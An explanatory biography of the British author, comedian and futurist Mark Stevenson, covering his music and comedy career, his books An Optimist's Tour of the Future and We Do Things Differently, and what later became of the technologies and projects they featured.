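# Mark Stevenson, British comedian, author and futurist

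## Cryptography, music and comedy, and how he came to write

Mark Stevenson (born 1971) is a British writer, speaker and adviser. He is best known for two books about people working on large problems, *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* (2011) and *We Do Things Differently* (2017), and for co-founding CUR8, which works in carbon removal (taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it). Event organisers usually bill him as a futurist, someone who studies possible futures and advises others on them. He has accepted the label only as a "reluctant futurist", according to Awakin's *Speaker*, and A-Speakers' *Why you should book Mark Stevenson for your next event* describes it as a label other people have given him.

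Stevenson was nearly forty when his first book came out. Most of this account of his earlier years comes from him, or from publishers, agents and speaker bureaux with a commercial interest in promoting him, though a few outside records help with the dates.

### Ovum, cryptography and Clear

Stevenson wanted to be a musician but studied information technology at the University of Salford, leaving in 1992 with a first-class degree. In *Conversations at Scarfes Bar*, a magazine profile based on an interview in late 2019, the journalist Charlotte Metcalf quotes him admitting that he "gamed the system" to get the degree while playing in the Manchester music scene.

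His first employer was Ovum, a technology analyst firm. Such firms sell research reports to businesses deciding which systems to buy. Stevenson co-wrote reports on online commerce and on smart cards (plastic cards with a chip inside). He also edited material on computer-aided software engineering, the use of software to automate parts of designing and writing other software. In its 2011 biography of him, the Elevate festival called the results "very heavy, expensive books".

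After Ovum he went freelance, mainly as a cryptography consultant. His biographies tend to call him an expert in "prime number cryptography", which presumably refers to public-key systems such as RSA. These rely on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but working back from the product to the primes is extremely slow. The owner of a key can therefore publish the product, which lets anyone encrypt a message, and keep secret the primes, which are needed to decrypt it. It isn't clear when he learned the subject. According to Elevate, he wrote about it while at the think tank. According to the publisher's copy carried by the bookshop Parnassus Books, he was an editor at the think tank and took up cryptography afterwards. Smart cards rely on encryption, so one subject could easily have led him to the other.

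The consulting paid for the music. Stevenson told Metcalf that he would talk to heads of security at the European Central Bank in Frankfurt, get on a plane and play a gig at the Water Rats in London. (The bank opened only in 1998, so the story belongs to the end of that decade or later.)

Of Stevenson's bands, Clear got furthest. He was a founding member, played bass, sang, and co-wrote the words and music. To pay for an album, the members set up a company and let fans own part of it. Backers on Kickstarter, which opened in 2009, typically get a copy of the record or some other reward instead of a stake. The band recorded the album in 2003 at the studios of Glenn Tilbrook, the singer with Squeeze, and had it mastered at Abbey Road.

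Fenton reviewed the album in *Clear Coming Round LP*, before its release date of 23 February 2004. He thought it was a highly professional and intelligent pop record, though the band overplayed a few hooks. One of the songs he singled out, "Johnny Marr was a Mistake", attacks the commercialisation of the music industry, which fits the way the album was financed. Some later accounts call the album *Coming Around*, but Fenton's title, *Coming Round*, is more reliable because he was writing at the time.

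It is harder to say how successful any of this was. Elevate credits Stevenson's band with "brief notoriety" in Japan, France and Chile. Lewis (2011), in *The optimism of Mark Stevenson*, repeated the claim about Chile under a heading that called him a "former pop star", though "semi-professional musician" is probably more accurate. Neither source names the band.

### Why he left, and why he wrote

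Clear split up in 2004 while recording its second album, according to Metcalf. Stevenson also lost what he called a "soulless corporate job", fired "by mutual consent". He had spent most of his money on music and was renting a bedsit. Friends with mortgages were complaining to him that they had built their own prisons, and it struck him that he was free to do whatever he liked. He told Metcalf that he decided to wage war on denialism and cynicism.

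Stevenson told the story differently around the time his first book was published. *A Conversation with Mark Stevenson*, in Forces of Geek, doesn't mention a sacking and mentions the music only briefly. He said that after years as a would-be musician who consulted on the side, he "got sensible", set up an IT marketing agency and realised that he hated it. He recalled telling a man at Microsoft that he didn't understand a word of the man's presentation. The man replied that he didn't either, but that everyone there talked like that and he would lose his job if he made it understandable. According to Stevenson, the subject was simple once you got down to it. He came away thinking that some companies had made a virtue of not communicating, and that something was wrong with his own life.

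He then asked himself what he cared about. He worried that people were not engaging with new and important knowledge, and that the public story about the future was so gloomy that it might bring about the failure it predicted. He said both worries led him to write the book.

In a third version, given in *Mark Stevenson*, a biography from the American radio programme Coast to Coast AM, he simply quit after a brief stint in "a proper job".

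These accounts may describe one departure or several. People use both "quit" and "fired by mutual consent" for a job that neither side wanted to continue, and even a founder can be eased out of an agency if other people own a share of it. The order of events is harder to reconcile. In the Forces of Geek and Coast to Coast AM versions, the sensible job comes after the years of music, whereas in Metcalf's version the job and the band end at about the same time. A short spell at the agency that began while Clear was still going would fit all three, but this is a guess, since Stevenson doesn't name or date the agency in either interview.

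According to the publisher's copy, Stevenson also wrote the book because he was "unexpectedly confronted with his own mortality", and he has said the same himself. Yet when Forces of Geek asked him why he wrote it, his long answer did not mention death. The two explanations can both be true, because a fright about dying could have prompted him to start a project that his other worries had already led him towards. The fright is also a convenient introduction to a book whose first visit was to people who discuss living for thousands of years, so it may have become more prominent in the telling.

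Metcalf reports that Stevenson was already performing comedy when, at a local party, he met a literary agent who lived nearby and who encouraged him to try something longer. Stevenson loved the travel writing of Michael Palin and Bill Bryson, and thought he could use that style to bring technical ideas to people who would never pick up a technical book. He had also named Palin and Bryson as models to Lloyd (2011), in *The Interview*, along with the science writers Simon Singh and Michael Brooks. He was travelling for the book by October 2009, when he was in the water as the Maldives government held a cabinet meeting on the seabed.

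Stevenson's dislike of cynicism is the most consistent part of his account. He brings it up in interviews almost nine years apart, connecting it to different events each time. This is decent evidence of what he thought he was doing, but it can't establish what happened at the agency.

### Stand-up as training

Stevenson went into comedy to learn how to explain difficult things to anybody. He told Forces of Geek that stand-up looked like the best way to do it. His reasoning makes sense. A lecture audience that has lost the thread will sit politely to the end, but a comedian finds out within seconds, because people who haven't followed the set-up can't laugh at the punchline.

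His first gig was in front of thirty hard-drinking East Londoners. He told jokes about Einstein, and by his own account everyone laughed.

He later made a larger claim to Metcalf, that once people have laughed at something they can no longer deny it is true. This is too strong, because audiences often laugh at stereotypes and tall stories. Laughter shows that they have understood the comedian, which was his original, more modest aim.

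Accounts of his subjects also differ. His stand-up was mainly about science, but the routines he described to Metcalf dealt with gender inequality, the erosion of democracy and climate change. He may well have done both, but the subjects he gave Metcalf are close to those A-Speakers uses to sell his talks, and his later work as an adviser may have influenced how he remembers his comedy.

The accounts also disagree on how much of a comedian he was. Metcalf writes of a "flourishing and viable career", while according to F4 Group's agency biography, *Mark Stevenson*, he spent a year at it. The praise on the book's page at Powell's comes from the *Irish Independent* and from Jack Milner, later his co-writer, who called him one of the cleverest stand-ups he had ever seen. Lewis was still calling him a stand-up in January 2011. Perhaps the most likely reading is that he performed regularly for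 a year and occasionally for some time afterwards.

### Flow Associates and ReAgency

Stevenson also worked outside comedy in these years. The Companies House register entry *Flow Associates Limited* records that he and Bridget McKenzie became directors of the company on 19 July 2006. He resigned on 1 January 2015, so he was a director throughout the time he wrote and promoted his first book.

Flow was a cultural learning consultancy that helped museums, galleries and archives teach the people who used them. McKenzie (2016), in *Design Thinking*, described its work as helping arts, museum and heritage organisations engage learners and develop their staff's skills. The publisher's 2011 description of Flow as "Britain's most respected cultural learning consultancy" was advertising.

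Biographies differ on who founded the company. The Skoll Foundation lists Stevenson as a founder and chief operating officer. UP Projects' *Bridget McKenzie* credits her with founding it and does not mention him. The register lists both at the company from the same day, so he has a fair claim to be a co-founder. Most of the knowledge of museums must have been hers, though, because she had been an education officer for Tate and head of learning at the British Library, while he had come from cryptography and marketing.

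ReAgency, a science communication agency, is less well documented. Stevenson told Forces of Geek that he had set it up, as he had Flow, and that learning and communication were at the core of both companies. Parnassus Books describes it as an agency for science communication "talent", which suggests that it represented people who could explain science to the public. By 2011 Stevenson had been earning a living from explaining things for several years, so the book was less of a leap than the move from cryptographer to comedian to author makes it sound.

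### *Octopus Soup!* and Quantum Pig

Comedy and music have since become a side career, according to his British publisher's biography, Profile Books' *Mark Stevenson*. He regards it as essential to his strategy work because he believes people decide with the heart and only afterwards find reasons. In 2011 he justified comedy as a way of making people understand, but he now also sees it as a way of moving them.

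When the first book came out, he told Lloyd he was working on a live comedy project with Michael Brooks. The more visible results came in February 2019, when an album and a play appeared within a week of each other.

The play, *Octopus Soup!*, is a farce he wrote with Milner. Its hero, Seymour Norse, is an insurance consultant so cautious that he wears two belts. He has one call to sell the head of a huge insurer his plan to transform the industry. A burglar interrupts him, and the two, both inept, devise an insurance scam. The play opened at the Belgrade Theatre in Coventry on 5 February, with the television presenter Nick Hancock in the lead, and toured until 4 May.

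Reviewers disagreed about whether *Octopus Soup!* was funny. Dungate, in *Octopus Soup, Jack Milner & Mark Stevenson, Belgrade Coventry and on tour*, gave it four stars and enjoyed its mockery of insurers. Goulden (2019), in *Plenty of belly-laughs in sharp comedy*, recommended it to anyone wanting a quirky farce. In The Boar's *Undoubtedly clever* (2019), the reviewer liked the premise but wanted more laughs. The harshest review, The Spy in the Stalls' *Octopus Soup!* (2019), gave the play two and a half stars in Windsor in April and reported that the audience "just didn't get many of the jokes".

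Stevenson told Metcalf that he was rewriting the script for a second tour in 2021, a plan he made before the pandemic closed the theatres. His literary agency, Aevitas Creative Management, writes in *Mark Stevenson* that the original tour finished "just before lockdown", though the gap was about ten months. It also promises productions abroad.

Quantum Pig is a duo that plays progressive rock, a style of rock known for long, many-part songs and large themes. Stevenson sings, plays bass and writes most of the lyrics, and the other member is the multi-instrumentalist Ian Faragher. They met in a pub, according to Gigradar's *Introducing* (2019), and the band began one drunken New Year's Eve when Faragher played him some rough sketches. Their first album, *Songs of Industry and Sunshine*, came out on 1 February 2019 and features Craig Blundell, Steven Wilson's drummer.

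The lyrics are recognisably by the author of the books. In Louder's *Quantum Pig reveal tracklisting and artwork for debut album*, Stevenson said the record was about the passage from a dying old world to a new one that has to emerge. The opening song is about the promise of renewable energy, and the last is a requiem for the Industrial Revolution. A twelve-minute piece between them covers the history and future of human exploration. Stevenson called it a "love letter to prog" in Louder's *Quantum Pig stream epic 12 minute Long Letter Home*. The Progressive Aspect's *Quantum Pig* (2019) describes an eclectic mix of pop, punk, rock and prog, and says the band had outgrown its origins as a side project. Metcalf mentions a nomination for a Limelight Award from *Prog* magazine that year.

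Stevenson told Metcalf to expect a second album in 2020. The Aevitas biography, which is undated but was written after the first lockdown, says the album and the band's first national tour are coming "later this year".

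## An Optimist's Tour of the Future and his views on AI

*An Optimist's Tour of the Future* came out in Britain on 6 January 2011 and in the United States the next month. In this travel book, Stevenson mostly visits laboratories, start-ups and farms. Lewis quotes Stevenson's tally of the trip as over 60,000 miles on four continents, more than thirty "geniuses", four robots and "two terrible conversations with computers". The trip took a year, according to The Marginalian's *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* (2011).

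Most of the people Stevenson interviewed were building the things he wrote about. This gets the reader close to the work, but it has an obvious bias, because inventors know best whether their devices work but are poor judges of whether anyone will buy them. Chemistry World's reviewer wrote that Stevenson never meets an idea with scepticism, but visits whoever is behind it, gets their point of view and adds some jokes, an approach the reviewer found refreshing. Stevenson disagrees, and told the book review site Bookbag that he writes at great length about the pessimistic possibilities. CleanTechies' reviewer, who had been put off by the prospect of lives lasting thousands of years, was relieved to find that Stevenson had doubts about it too.

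Both reviewers may be right, because someone can be sceptical about whether a technology will succeed or about whether its success would be good for us. Blue and Green Tomorrow's *Book review* describes a book that explores what the future will look like if the technology succeeds. In discussing long life, Stevenson likewise asks whether it would be good for us and spends less time on whether it will happen.

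Stevenson (2011) groups the chapters of *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* under Man, Machine, Mother Earth and Me. Man covers life extension and genetics. Machine covers robots, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and the internet, and Mother Earth covers climate and energy. The last part, whose title Chemistry World gives as "re-boot", is about how readers think about these subjects. According to The Marginalian, two of the habits of mind Stevenson wants to change are assuming that the future will arrive in a straight line and expecting innovation to come from the top.

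### Transhumanism and the thousand-year life

Stevenson started his tour at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and the university closed in 2024. He went there to discuss transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. He told Forces of Geek that the debate was a "car-crash of science, technology, ethics and social policy", and that this was its attraction. He wanted to disorientate himself so that he would have to untangle everything, which led him to people working on genetics, robotics and AI. He called the chapter "The world's most dangerous idea", which is the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's description of transhumanism.

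Stevenson's own definition of the term is that humans can transcend their limits and live for thousands of years. He does not say that they should, which is what most of the argument is about.

Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist (someone who studies ageing), told Stevenson that people could live to 1,000. The number comes from a longer chain of reasoning than the work on rodents to which Lewis attributes it. De Grey treats ageing as damage that builds up in the body and that medicine could periodically repair. Early repairs would only have to keep patients alive until better ones arrived. People would still die of accidents and infections, perhaps at the rate of healthy young adults now. If the risk of dying stayed at one in a thousand each year, the average life would last about a thousand years. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the repairs work, and nobody has yet shown that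 they can extend a human life in this way.

Bookbag's interviewer asked Stevenson whether he would sign up. He said he struggled with the question and thought he ought to. A younger body appealed to him, but he worried that what was good for him might be bad for humankind. He said that, "selfishly", he would like 300 years or more, to study maths, release a "killer rock album" and perhaps understand why people like cricket.

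He also suggested that longer lives might not cause much overcrowding, because world population looked set to peak at around nine billion and then decline. The United Nations now expects a peak of just over ten billion, but the main problem with the argument is that forecasters predict a decline because they assume people will go on dying at roughly the usual ages. If large numbers of people lived much longer, the forecast would no longer apply, so it can't be used to show that there would be room for them.

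### Robots, equations and the singularity

Cynthia Breazeal builds social robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She works from the idea that machines will learn more easily from ordinary people if they can read and give the signals people use with each other, such as a glance or a puzzled face. In *Son of Furby*, Raloff describes one of her robots, a "social critter-droid" called Leonardo, and compares it with the Furby, a talking toy. Stevenson's chapter title "Can you turn all the buttons on?" sounds like one of Leonardo's lessons, in which a person taught it to press coloured buttons.

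The publisher's blurb for Stevenson's *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* advertises a robot "with mood swings". In Breazeal's earlier robot Kismet, at least, a mood was a set of numbers. The program kept a running score for needs such as company and stimulation. When a score drifted too far, the robot's face changed, which usually prompted the person in front of it to attend to that need. Stevenson's reaction to talking with machines seems less enthusiastic than the blurb, judging by his two terrible conversations with them.

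At Cornell he almost certainly met Hod Lipson, whose laboratory made Eureqa, a program that finds equations to fit measurements, such as the positions of a swinging pendulum. It generates random equations, keeps those that fit best, then alters and recombines them over many rounds. It also selects for short equations, because a long enough equation can fit anything. Eureqa recovered known laws of motion from pendulum data without being given any physics.

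Lipson also wanted to use the program on problems whose answers nobody knew. Cornell Alumni Magazine reports that he and the Vanderbilt physicist John Wikswo were using it to model drug addiction, yeast growth and how cells respond to pathogens. In one arrangement, Eureqa ran at Cornell and controlled experiments at Vanderbilt over the internet. A program like this can produce an equation that predicts well but that no biologist can interpret. Stevenson's next chapter title, "Like explaining Shakespeare to a dog", probably refers to this difficulty, with humans as the dog. In his interview with Forces of Geek, he mentions Cornell only as one of the "research powerhouses" he visited.

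The tour ends with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, according to Kelly's *Book Review of An Optimist's Tour of the Future* (2011). Kurzweil predicts a "singularity", a period when technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. In Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil*, he says that people expect linear growth, but information technology grows exponentially. Thirty steps of one take you to thirty, while thirty doublings take you to a billion. He told the magazine that by the 2040s we would be able to multiply human intelligence a billionfold.

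His dates have hardly moved since. A 2024 *Observer* interview, which Currier quotes on an ethics blog, repeats the predictions of his 2005 book: human-level AI by 2029, and a merger of people and computers around 2045. The predicted increase in intelligence has shrunk from a billionfold to a millionfold, but that is a difference of only ten doublings. The interviewer thought that some of the predictions "no longer seem so wacky", and progress since then has made the 2029 date look more reasonable. The weak point is the step from computing power to intelligence. Computing power has a long record of doubling, but intelligence has no agreed unit for measuring a billionfold increase.

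Stevenson evidently took the lesson about straight lines from Kurzweil, or at least shared it, but he puts more emphasis on how the technologies combine, which he told both interviewers "blew my mind". He complained to Forces of Geek that science fiction tends to change one thing at a time, so that people have laser weapons and spacecraft while their medicine and economy look the same as ours. He also told Bookbag that wisdom must keep pace with technology, and that this isn't always easy. He doesn't say in these remarks whether he thinks Kurzweil is right.

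### The case for optimism

Stevenson's claim in 2011 was more cautious than the title *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* suggests. He told Bookbag he wasn't saying the future will be better, only that it could be, and that people need to remember this and fight for it. He later called himself "possibilistic", which fits better than "optimist". His argument for this position has four steps, and some are better than others.

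Stevenson begins by saying that many of the solutions already exist. He told both interviewers that the book contains nothing made up or hoped for, only "stuff that's happening right now". That is hard to reconcile with its discussion of people living for a thousand years. His favourite kind of example fits the claim better, such as using solar power and synthetic biology (the engineering of living cells) to turn carbon dioxide from the air into petrol. He said the technology existed and that "that will come" when asked to look ahead a couple more generations, by which point it would be cheaper than fossil fuels. It still isn't cheaper, and ExxonMobil, which began funding research on fuel from algae in 2009, gave up in 2023. A technology can work in a laboratory for decades without becoming a solution, mostly because it costs too much.

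Stevenson next argues that fatalism can fulfil itself, which was one of his reasons for writing the book. This is plausible because people who think nothing will work don't invest or campaign. But gloomy forecasts can also make people act, as when warnings about the ozone layer led governments to restrict the chemicals that were destroying it. The harm seems to come from believing that action is useless, and a frightening forecast need not include that belief. Stevenson partly accepts this. He says wishful thinkers are even less useful than cynics because they mix denial and hope into apathy, whereas a cynic can at least be treated as a "critical friend".

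He also told Bookbag that if we can't imagine a better future, we certainly can't make it. This is too strong, since Alexander Fleming found penicillin by accident on a contaminated dish.

The third step is that technology is a "dumb tool" and what matters is how people use it. Stevenson said this in answer to a question about Twitter, where it is a fair reply to people who feel that Twitter has been forced on them, since they can turn it off. He added that Socrates had worried that writing would ruin our memories. The claim is weaker as a general principle, and Stevenson contradicted it in the same season. He told Bookbag that technology "has its own wants and needs", an idea he took from the writer Kevin Kelly, and that it arises as a consequence of itself and of our growing dependence on it. If we depend on a technology, we can't simply turn it off. His visit to Cornell also raises a problem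 for the claim. Lipson decided what Eureqa was for, but a program that runs experiments and finds equations its users can't follow gives them less control than a hammer would.

Finally, Stevenson expected accidents, including "a biotech Three Mile Island and a nanotech 9/11". He said that people would die but that very likely many more would be saved. He gave Bookbag almost the same answer, without mentioning the people saved. The comparisons are odd because the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, while the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, were deliberate, and preventing an attack takes different work from preventing an accident.

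The claim about lives saved is probably true of most medical technology. Covid-19 vaccines alone saved millions. But it's a claim about averages, and it could hold every year until one very large disaster reversed it. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where his tour began, spent much of their time on such disasters. Stevenson doesn't offer numbers, and he says the real question is how to take the good and minimise the bad.

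### What Jeremy Williams and the other critics said

In his Earthbound Report review, *An Optimist's Tour of the Future, by Mark Stevenson*, Jeremy Williams enjoyed the book but wasn't persuaded by it. His main objection is that technology "doesn't exist in a vacuum", because culture and politics constrain it. He mentions North Korea and the disputes over stem cell research in the United States and genetically modified food in Britain. He also asks whether we should do everything we can do, and suspects that Donald Trump would be first in line if the means to live forever existed.

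Stevenson had anticipated some of this. He told Bookbag that politics, rather than technical limits, had kept most people out of space, and that he would miss emotional and institutional innovations more than technological ones. But he had lost faith in governments and thought the answers on energy would come "from the network", meaning people who organise themselves without a hierarchy. In 2011 he hoped to help launch The Age of Smart, a project that would let people use mobile phones to set each other challenges on climate change and development.

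Events over the following decade supported Williams's view, at least on energy. Solar power became cheap largely because governments, first Germany's and then China's, paid for much of it or helped build the factories, while the network played a much smaller part.

Williams's favourite chapter was the simplest, about Australian farmers who keep their livestock moving, as wild herds do, and say that this stores carbon in the soil and protects the land against drought. Scientists still disagree about how much carbon it stores. The method needs hardly any new equipment. If it works as well as the farmers say, habit, money or belief must be stopping more people from using it, as Williams argued. He thought Stevenson's future was about an individual "me" when it should have been about a collective "we". He ended by saying that beliefs would make more difference to the future than technologies,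 and that he couldn't care about space travel while a billion people lacked running water.

Other critics objected to the jokes. Kelly, in the *Scotsman*, thought the idea of the book was "neat" but disliked its "inappropriate, wise-cracking levity throughout". Marek Kohn complained in the *Financial Times* that trivialities got in the way of the important details. Stevenson had learned to use comedy to keep an audience's attention, and readers who wouldn't otherwise open a science book may need that. But the complaint has some force, because a joke can take the place of a follow-up question, which is the important one to ask someone like de Grey.

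In the *Guardian*, Jon Turney praised the book as "a measured effort to take stock of the reasons for hope". Stevenson's account of his own position is also measured, which is some defence against the charge that he believed whatever he was told.

The praise on the publisher's page is less useful. It quotes the *Financial Times* on the "impressive list of interviewees" but omits its mention of trivialities. It also quotes the *Scotsman* on "dozens of laugh-out-loud moments", so either the paper reviewed the book twice or Kelly's opinion was more mixed than his complaint suggests. Chris Anderson, the curator of the TED conferences, calls the journey "exhilarating", but he was one of Stevenson's interviewees. The *New Statesman* quote comes from Lewis, whose magazine was running an article by Stevenson that week.

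### Three examples, fifteen years on

Williams describes a visit to an old Polaroid factory that was printing solar panels. The company was almost certainly Konarka, which had taken over a Polaroid plant in New Bedford, Massachusetts. It printed a light-absorbing plastic onto rolls of film and hoped that cheap production would make up for low efficiency. Stevenson told Forces of Geek that the savvier oil companies were investing in this kind of solar technology, and both Chevron and Total had put money into Konarka. The company filed for bankruptcy in June 2012, about a month before the date Profile gives for the British paperback. Stevenson was right to be optimistic about solar power, but ordinary silicon panels had become so cheap that there was little room left for Konarka's less efficient product.

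The American publisher's blurb for Stevenson's *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* mentions "the Spaniard who's putting a hotel in space". This must be Xavier Claramunt, a Barcelona architect whose company, Galactic Suite, planned to open in 2012 and charge about three million euros for a three-night stay. The company never launched anything. Stevenson's broader forecast, that space would become much cheaper over the next hundred years, has done far better, since reusable rockets cut the price of reaching orbit within about a decade.

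Klaus Lackner's machine for taking carbon dioxide out of the air has the most mixed record. Lackner, then at Columbia University, used a resin that absorbs the gas when dry and releases it when wet, which saves much of the energy that other methods use for heat. Lewis called the method cheap and efficient and reported that Lackner needed $20 million for a commercial prototype. Lackner moved to Arizona State University in 2014, where a company called Carbon Collect put up a full-sized version, the "MechanicalTree", in 2022. Other companies, using different chemistry, reached commercial operation first, and their costs still run to hundreds of dollars a tonne. The idea has lasted, and Stevenson later co-founded a company in the field.

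These three examples are too few to give a success rate, but all of them failed or stalled over money, the subject on which Stevenson's interviewees were least reliable.

### Later statements on AI

Stevenson has returned to AI in public at least twice. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, he and his co-presenters, the comedian Jon Richardson and the writer Ed Gillespie, released a podcast episode called "It's A.I. Wonderful Life". In 2024 he discussed AI at the Hay Festival with Timandra Harkness, who wrote *Technology is Not the Problem*, in an event chaired by the environmentalist Martin Wright. Hay Festival's *Timandra Harkness and Mark Stevenson talk to Martin Wright* (2024) gives the event's title as "AI: Nothing to Fear?" and frames the question as a choice between a looming apocalypse and a new golden age, but doesn't indicate which view each speaker leaned towards.

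AI is not one of Stevenson's main speaking topics. None of the four keynotes listed by the speakers' bureau A-Speakers is about AI, although one covers technology along with energy, governance, health and commerce. A 2026 profile from another bureau, Speakers Associates, lists "future of technology and society" as one of six topics but gives much more space to climate, democracy and market risk. No published statement by Stevenson on AI alignment or regulation is readily available.

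## We Do Things Differently and the idea of systems change

Profile published Stevenson's *We Do Things Differently: The Outsiders Rebooting Our World* in Britain on 5 January 2017, almost exactly six years after his first book. Overlook published the American edition on 16 January 2018. Stevenson has also used the main title as the name of his consultancy.

Stevenson's first book was mostly about what new technology might bring, while *We Do Things Differently* starts from what was already failing. According to the publisher's summary, the old models for education, healthcare, government, food and energy are "creaking", and he travelled across four continents to find people who had built something better.

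In a passage quoted in Christchurch City Libraries' *We do things differently*, he also writes that, to be included, an innovation "had to be working and I had to be able to see it working". He wanted to touch it and to meet both the people who made it and the people who benefited from it.

Under the rule, Stevenson would have had to leave much out of his first book, including the thousand-year life and the hotel in space. But he could probably still have included Konarka's printed solar panels, and Konarka went bankrupt the year after that book came out. A visit can show that something works, but it is harder to tell from a visit whether it will last or spread. The second book is now old enough for readers to check whether its examples have done so.

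### What systems change means

Systems change means altering the rules, incentives and institutions that produce a problem, instead of treating its symptoms. If people in a poor town can't afford their heating, a grant towards their bills treats the symptom. Changing who owns the heating plant and where the money for fuel goes would be systems change.

That is roughly what Stevenson found in Güssing, a small town in Austria. According to Ecohustler's *We Do Things Differently*, the residents, led by their mayor, Peter Vadasz, took control of their energy supply, switched their homes to local renewable energy and became richer. The American publisher's summary of Stevenson's *We Do Things Differently* (2018) adds that the mayor built a biomass plant, which gets energy from plant matter, and ran it on a by-product of a local flooring company. Money that would have gone to fuel from outside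 the town could stay there.

Stevenson cares about ownership at least as much as fuel. He calls for "a wholesale rethink" of who produces energy and who owns the means of producing it. He imagines connecting many such towns through an "Enternet", an internet for energy, so that large companies would no longer dominate the supply. Other towns could copy the ownership model, but not all have a flooring factory nearby to supply fuel.

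He also thinks the decisive changes are in how people deal with each other, and that technology is secondary. He sees a use for his comedy and music here, since he considers systems change "dead in the water" unless it moves people.

### Rice in Mali and farms in Detroit

In Mali, Stevenson met Gaoussou Traore, who was working to improve the System of Rice Intensification and spread it across West Africa. The method is meant to help farmers grow more rice without more water or bought chemicals. Farmers using it plant younger seedlings, one at a time and further apart, and keep the soil moist instead of flooding it. Each plant then has more light and air and grows stronger roots.

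Ecohustler reports that the farming methods in this part of the book raise yields by up to 80% without irrigation or petrochemicals. That figure is the best result, and a farmer deciding whether to switch would want to know the typical one. The baseline also matters, because almost any careful method will improve a badly run field.

Nobody needs to buy a machine or a licence to grow rice this way, so farmers can pass the method on to each other. But this also means few companies have a reason to promote it. Farmers also have to weed more, because standing water no longer holds back the weeds. Obstacles like these can slow the spread of a method even if it works in every field where people try it.

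Industrial decline left Detroit with empty land and too few jobs. Residents built greenhouses and community farms, which the American publisher credits with creating jobs and promoting healthy eating. Stevenson ate a meal on the parking lot where the food had grown. His guide, Ashley Atkinson, told him the goal was a "food sovereign city", in which people grow most of their food locally.

The farms clearly passed his test, since he ate what they produced. But the food sovereign city was still a goal, and Ecohustler gives no figure for how much of Detroit's food the farms supplied. The rule is generally hard to apply to systems change. Stevenson could see a farm working, but he is interested in a claim about the whole city, which nobody could have shown him.

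### A school in Lincolnshire

Metcalf mentions that the book features a former nightclub owner who became an "inspirational headmaster" in Lincolnshire. She doesn't name him, but he is probably Carl Jarvis, who was head of Hartsholme Primary School in Lincoln. Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, rated Hartsholme unsatisfactory in 2007. According to The Lincolnite, the school then received the top judgement in Ofsted's annual report for 2010/11.

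Jarvis said the staff took "real ownership of their lessons". The school had also received £4.5 million of investment, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the way it was run.

The school's later record is mixed. AllSchools' *Hartsholme Academy* lists a grade of "requires improvement", the second lowest of four, in March 2023. Find Great Schools' *Hartsholme Academy* reports that inspectors had judged it good in every area by June 2025. That year, 49% of its oldest pupils reached the expected standard in reading, writing and maths, compared with 62% nationally.

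If this is the school Stevenson visited, it did not stay outstanding. The grades don't show whether the teaching he admired stopped working or whether the school stopped teaching that way. Ofsted has changed its criteria several times since 2011, and test results depend partly on which children a school takes in. It is reasonable to conclude only that a good school can't be relied on to stay good without continuing effort.

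### The engine that runs on air

The case with the fullest later record is that of Peter Dearman, the "shed inventor" in the publisher's blurb. Dearman, a self-taught engineer from Bishop's Stortford in Hertfordshire, built a piston engine powered by liquid air or liquid nitrogen. Stevenson presents it as an answer to two problems: wind and solar power need storage for the hours when they produce too little, and farmers in poorer countries lose food because they can't keep it cold.

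It takes electricity to cool air until it turns liquid, and the engine recovers some of that energy, so air is not really its fuel. Ingenia's *Delivering clean cold and power* explains that warm water enters the cylinder first, followed by extremely cold liquid nitrogen. The nitrogen boils, expanding to nearly 700 times its volume at room temperature, and pushes the piston down. An expanding gas normally cools and loses force, but the water keeps supplying heat, so the push lasts longer. The cold is also useful in a refrigerated lorry.

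Dearman's early work involved Coke bottles, a beer keg and pieces of string, according to *All From A Garage In Bishop Stortford*, a HuffPost article by the departing chief executive of his company. By around the time the book came out, the invention had attracted tens of millions of pounds from government, investors and industry. Stevenson could see a working machine, but the company was still road-testing it as a refrigeration unit with Sainsbury's.

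In August 2019 the trailer-leasing firm TIP was putting Dearman's refrigeration units into trailers for its customers, according to FleetOwner's *TIP to deploy Dearman's zero-emissions refrigeration system* (2019). Less than four months later Dearman was insolvent, and administrators were appointed to take it over on 6 December, according to The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2019).

*Dearman Engine Company enters administration* (2020), by the administrators' lawyers, Jones Day, reports that the company had borrowed heavily to develop its technology and was running out of cash, while its creditors and shareholders were in dispute. The administrators sold the business and saved most of the jobs. These problems don't mean that the engine had stopped working. Stevenson could not have found them by following his rule, because a visitor can't learn about a company's debts by watching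 its engine run.

While working on an air-powered car, Dearman saw that the same principle could also store electricity for the grid, and a separate company, Highview, took up the idea. *How liquid air could help keep the lights on*, a 2019 BBC report by Harrabin, describes Dearman as a passive shareholder in Highview. The company's plants use cheap electricity to liquefy air, then warm the air when demand rises so that it expands and drives a turbine. They also store the heat released when the air is compressed and use it for the warming. With this heat, the plants return between 60 and 70% of the electricity they use, up from about 50%.

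Highview's progress has been slow. Energy-Storage.news' *Construction of 250MWh liquid air ‘CRYOBattery’ has begun in UK* (2020) gives 2023 as the opening date for Highview's first commercial plant, in Greater Manchester. Five years later, the same outlet reported the start of construction again in *Liquid air energy storage startup Highview breaks ground at 300MWh UK project* (2025). In Centrica's *Highview surpasses half a billion pounds of funding*, one of the investors expects the liquid-air storage to be operating by 2027, which would be ten years after the book was published.

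Highview also plans two much larger plants, at Hunterston in Scotland and Killingholme in Lincolnshire. In 2025 both were eligible for a government-backed scheme that guarantees storage projects a minimum income and caps the maximum, according to Power Magazine's *Highview Power’s Two UK LAES Projects Advance in Ofgem’s Cap and Floor*. The energy regulator, Ofgem, had 77 eligible projects to choose from. Its *Long duration electricity storage window 1* (2026), updated on 4 December 2026, confirms the sixteen it proposed in June, which include neither of Highview's. REA's *Ofgem consultation* (2026) lists eleven of the sixteen as using lithium-ion batteries and none as using liquid air. Highview can try again, since Ofgem supports further rounds.

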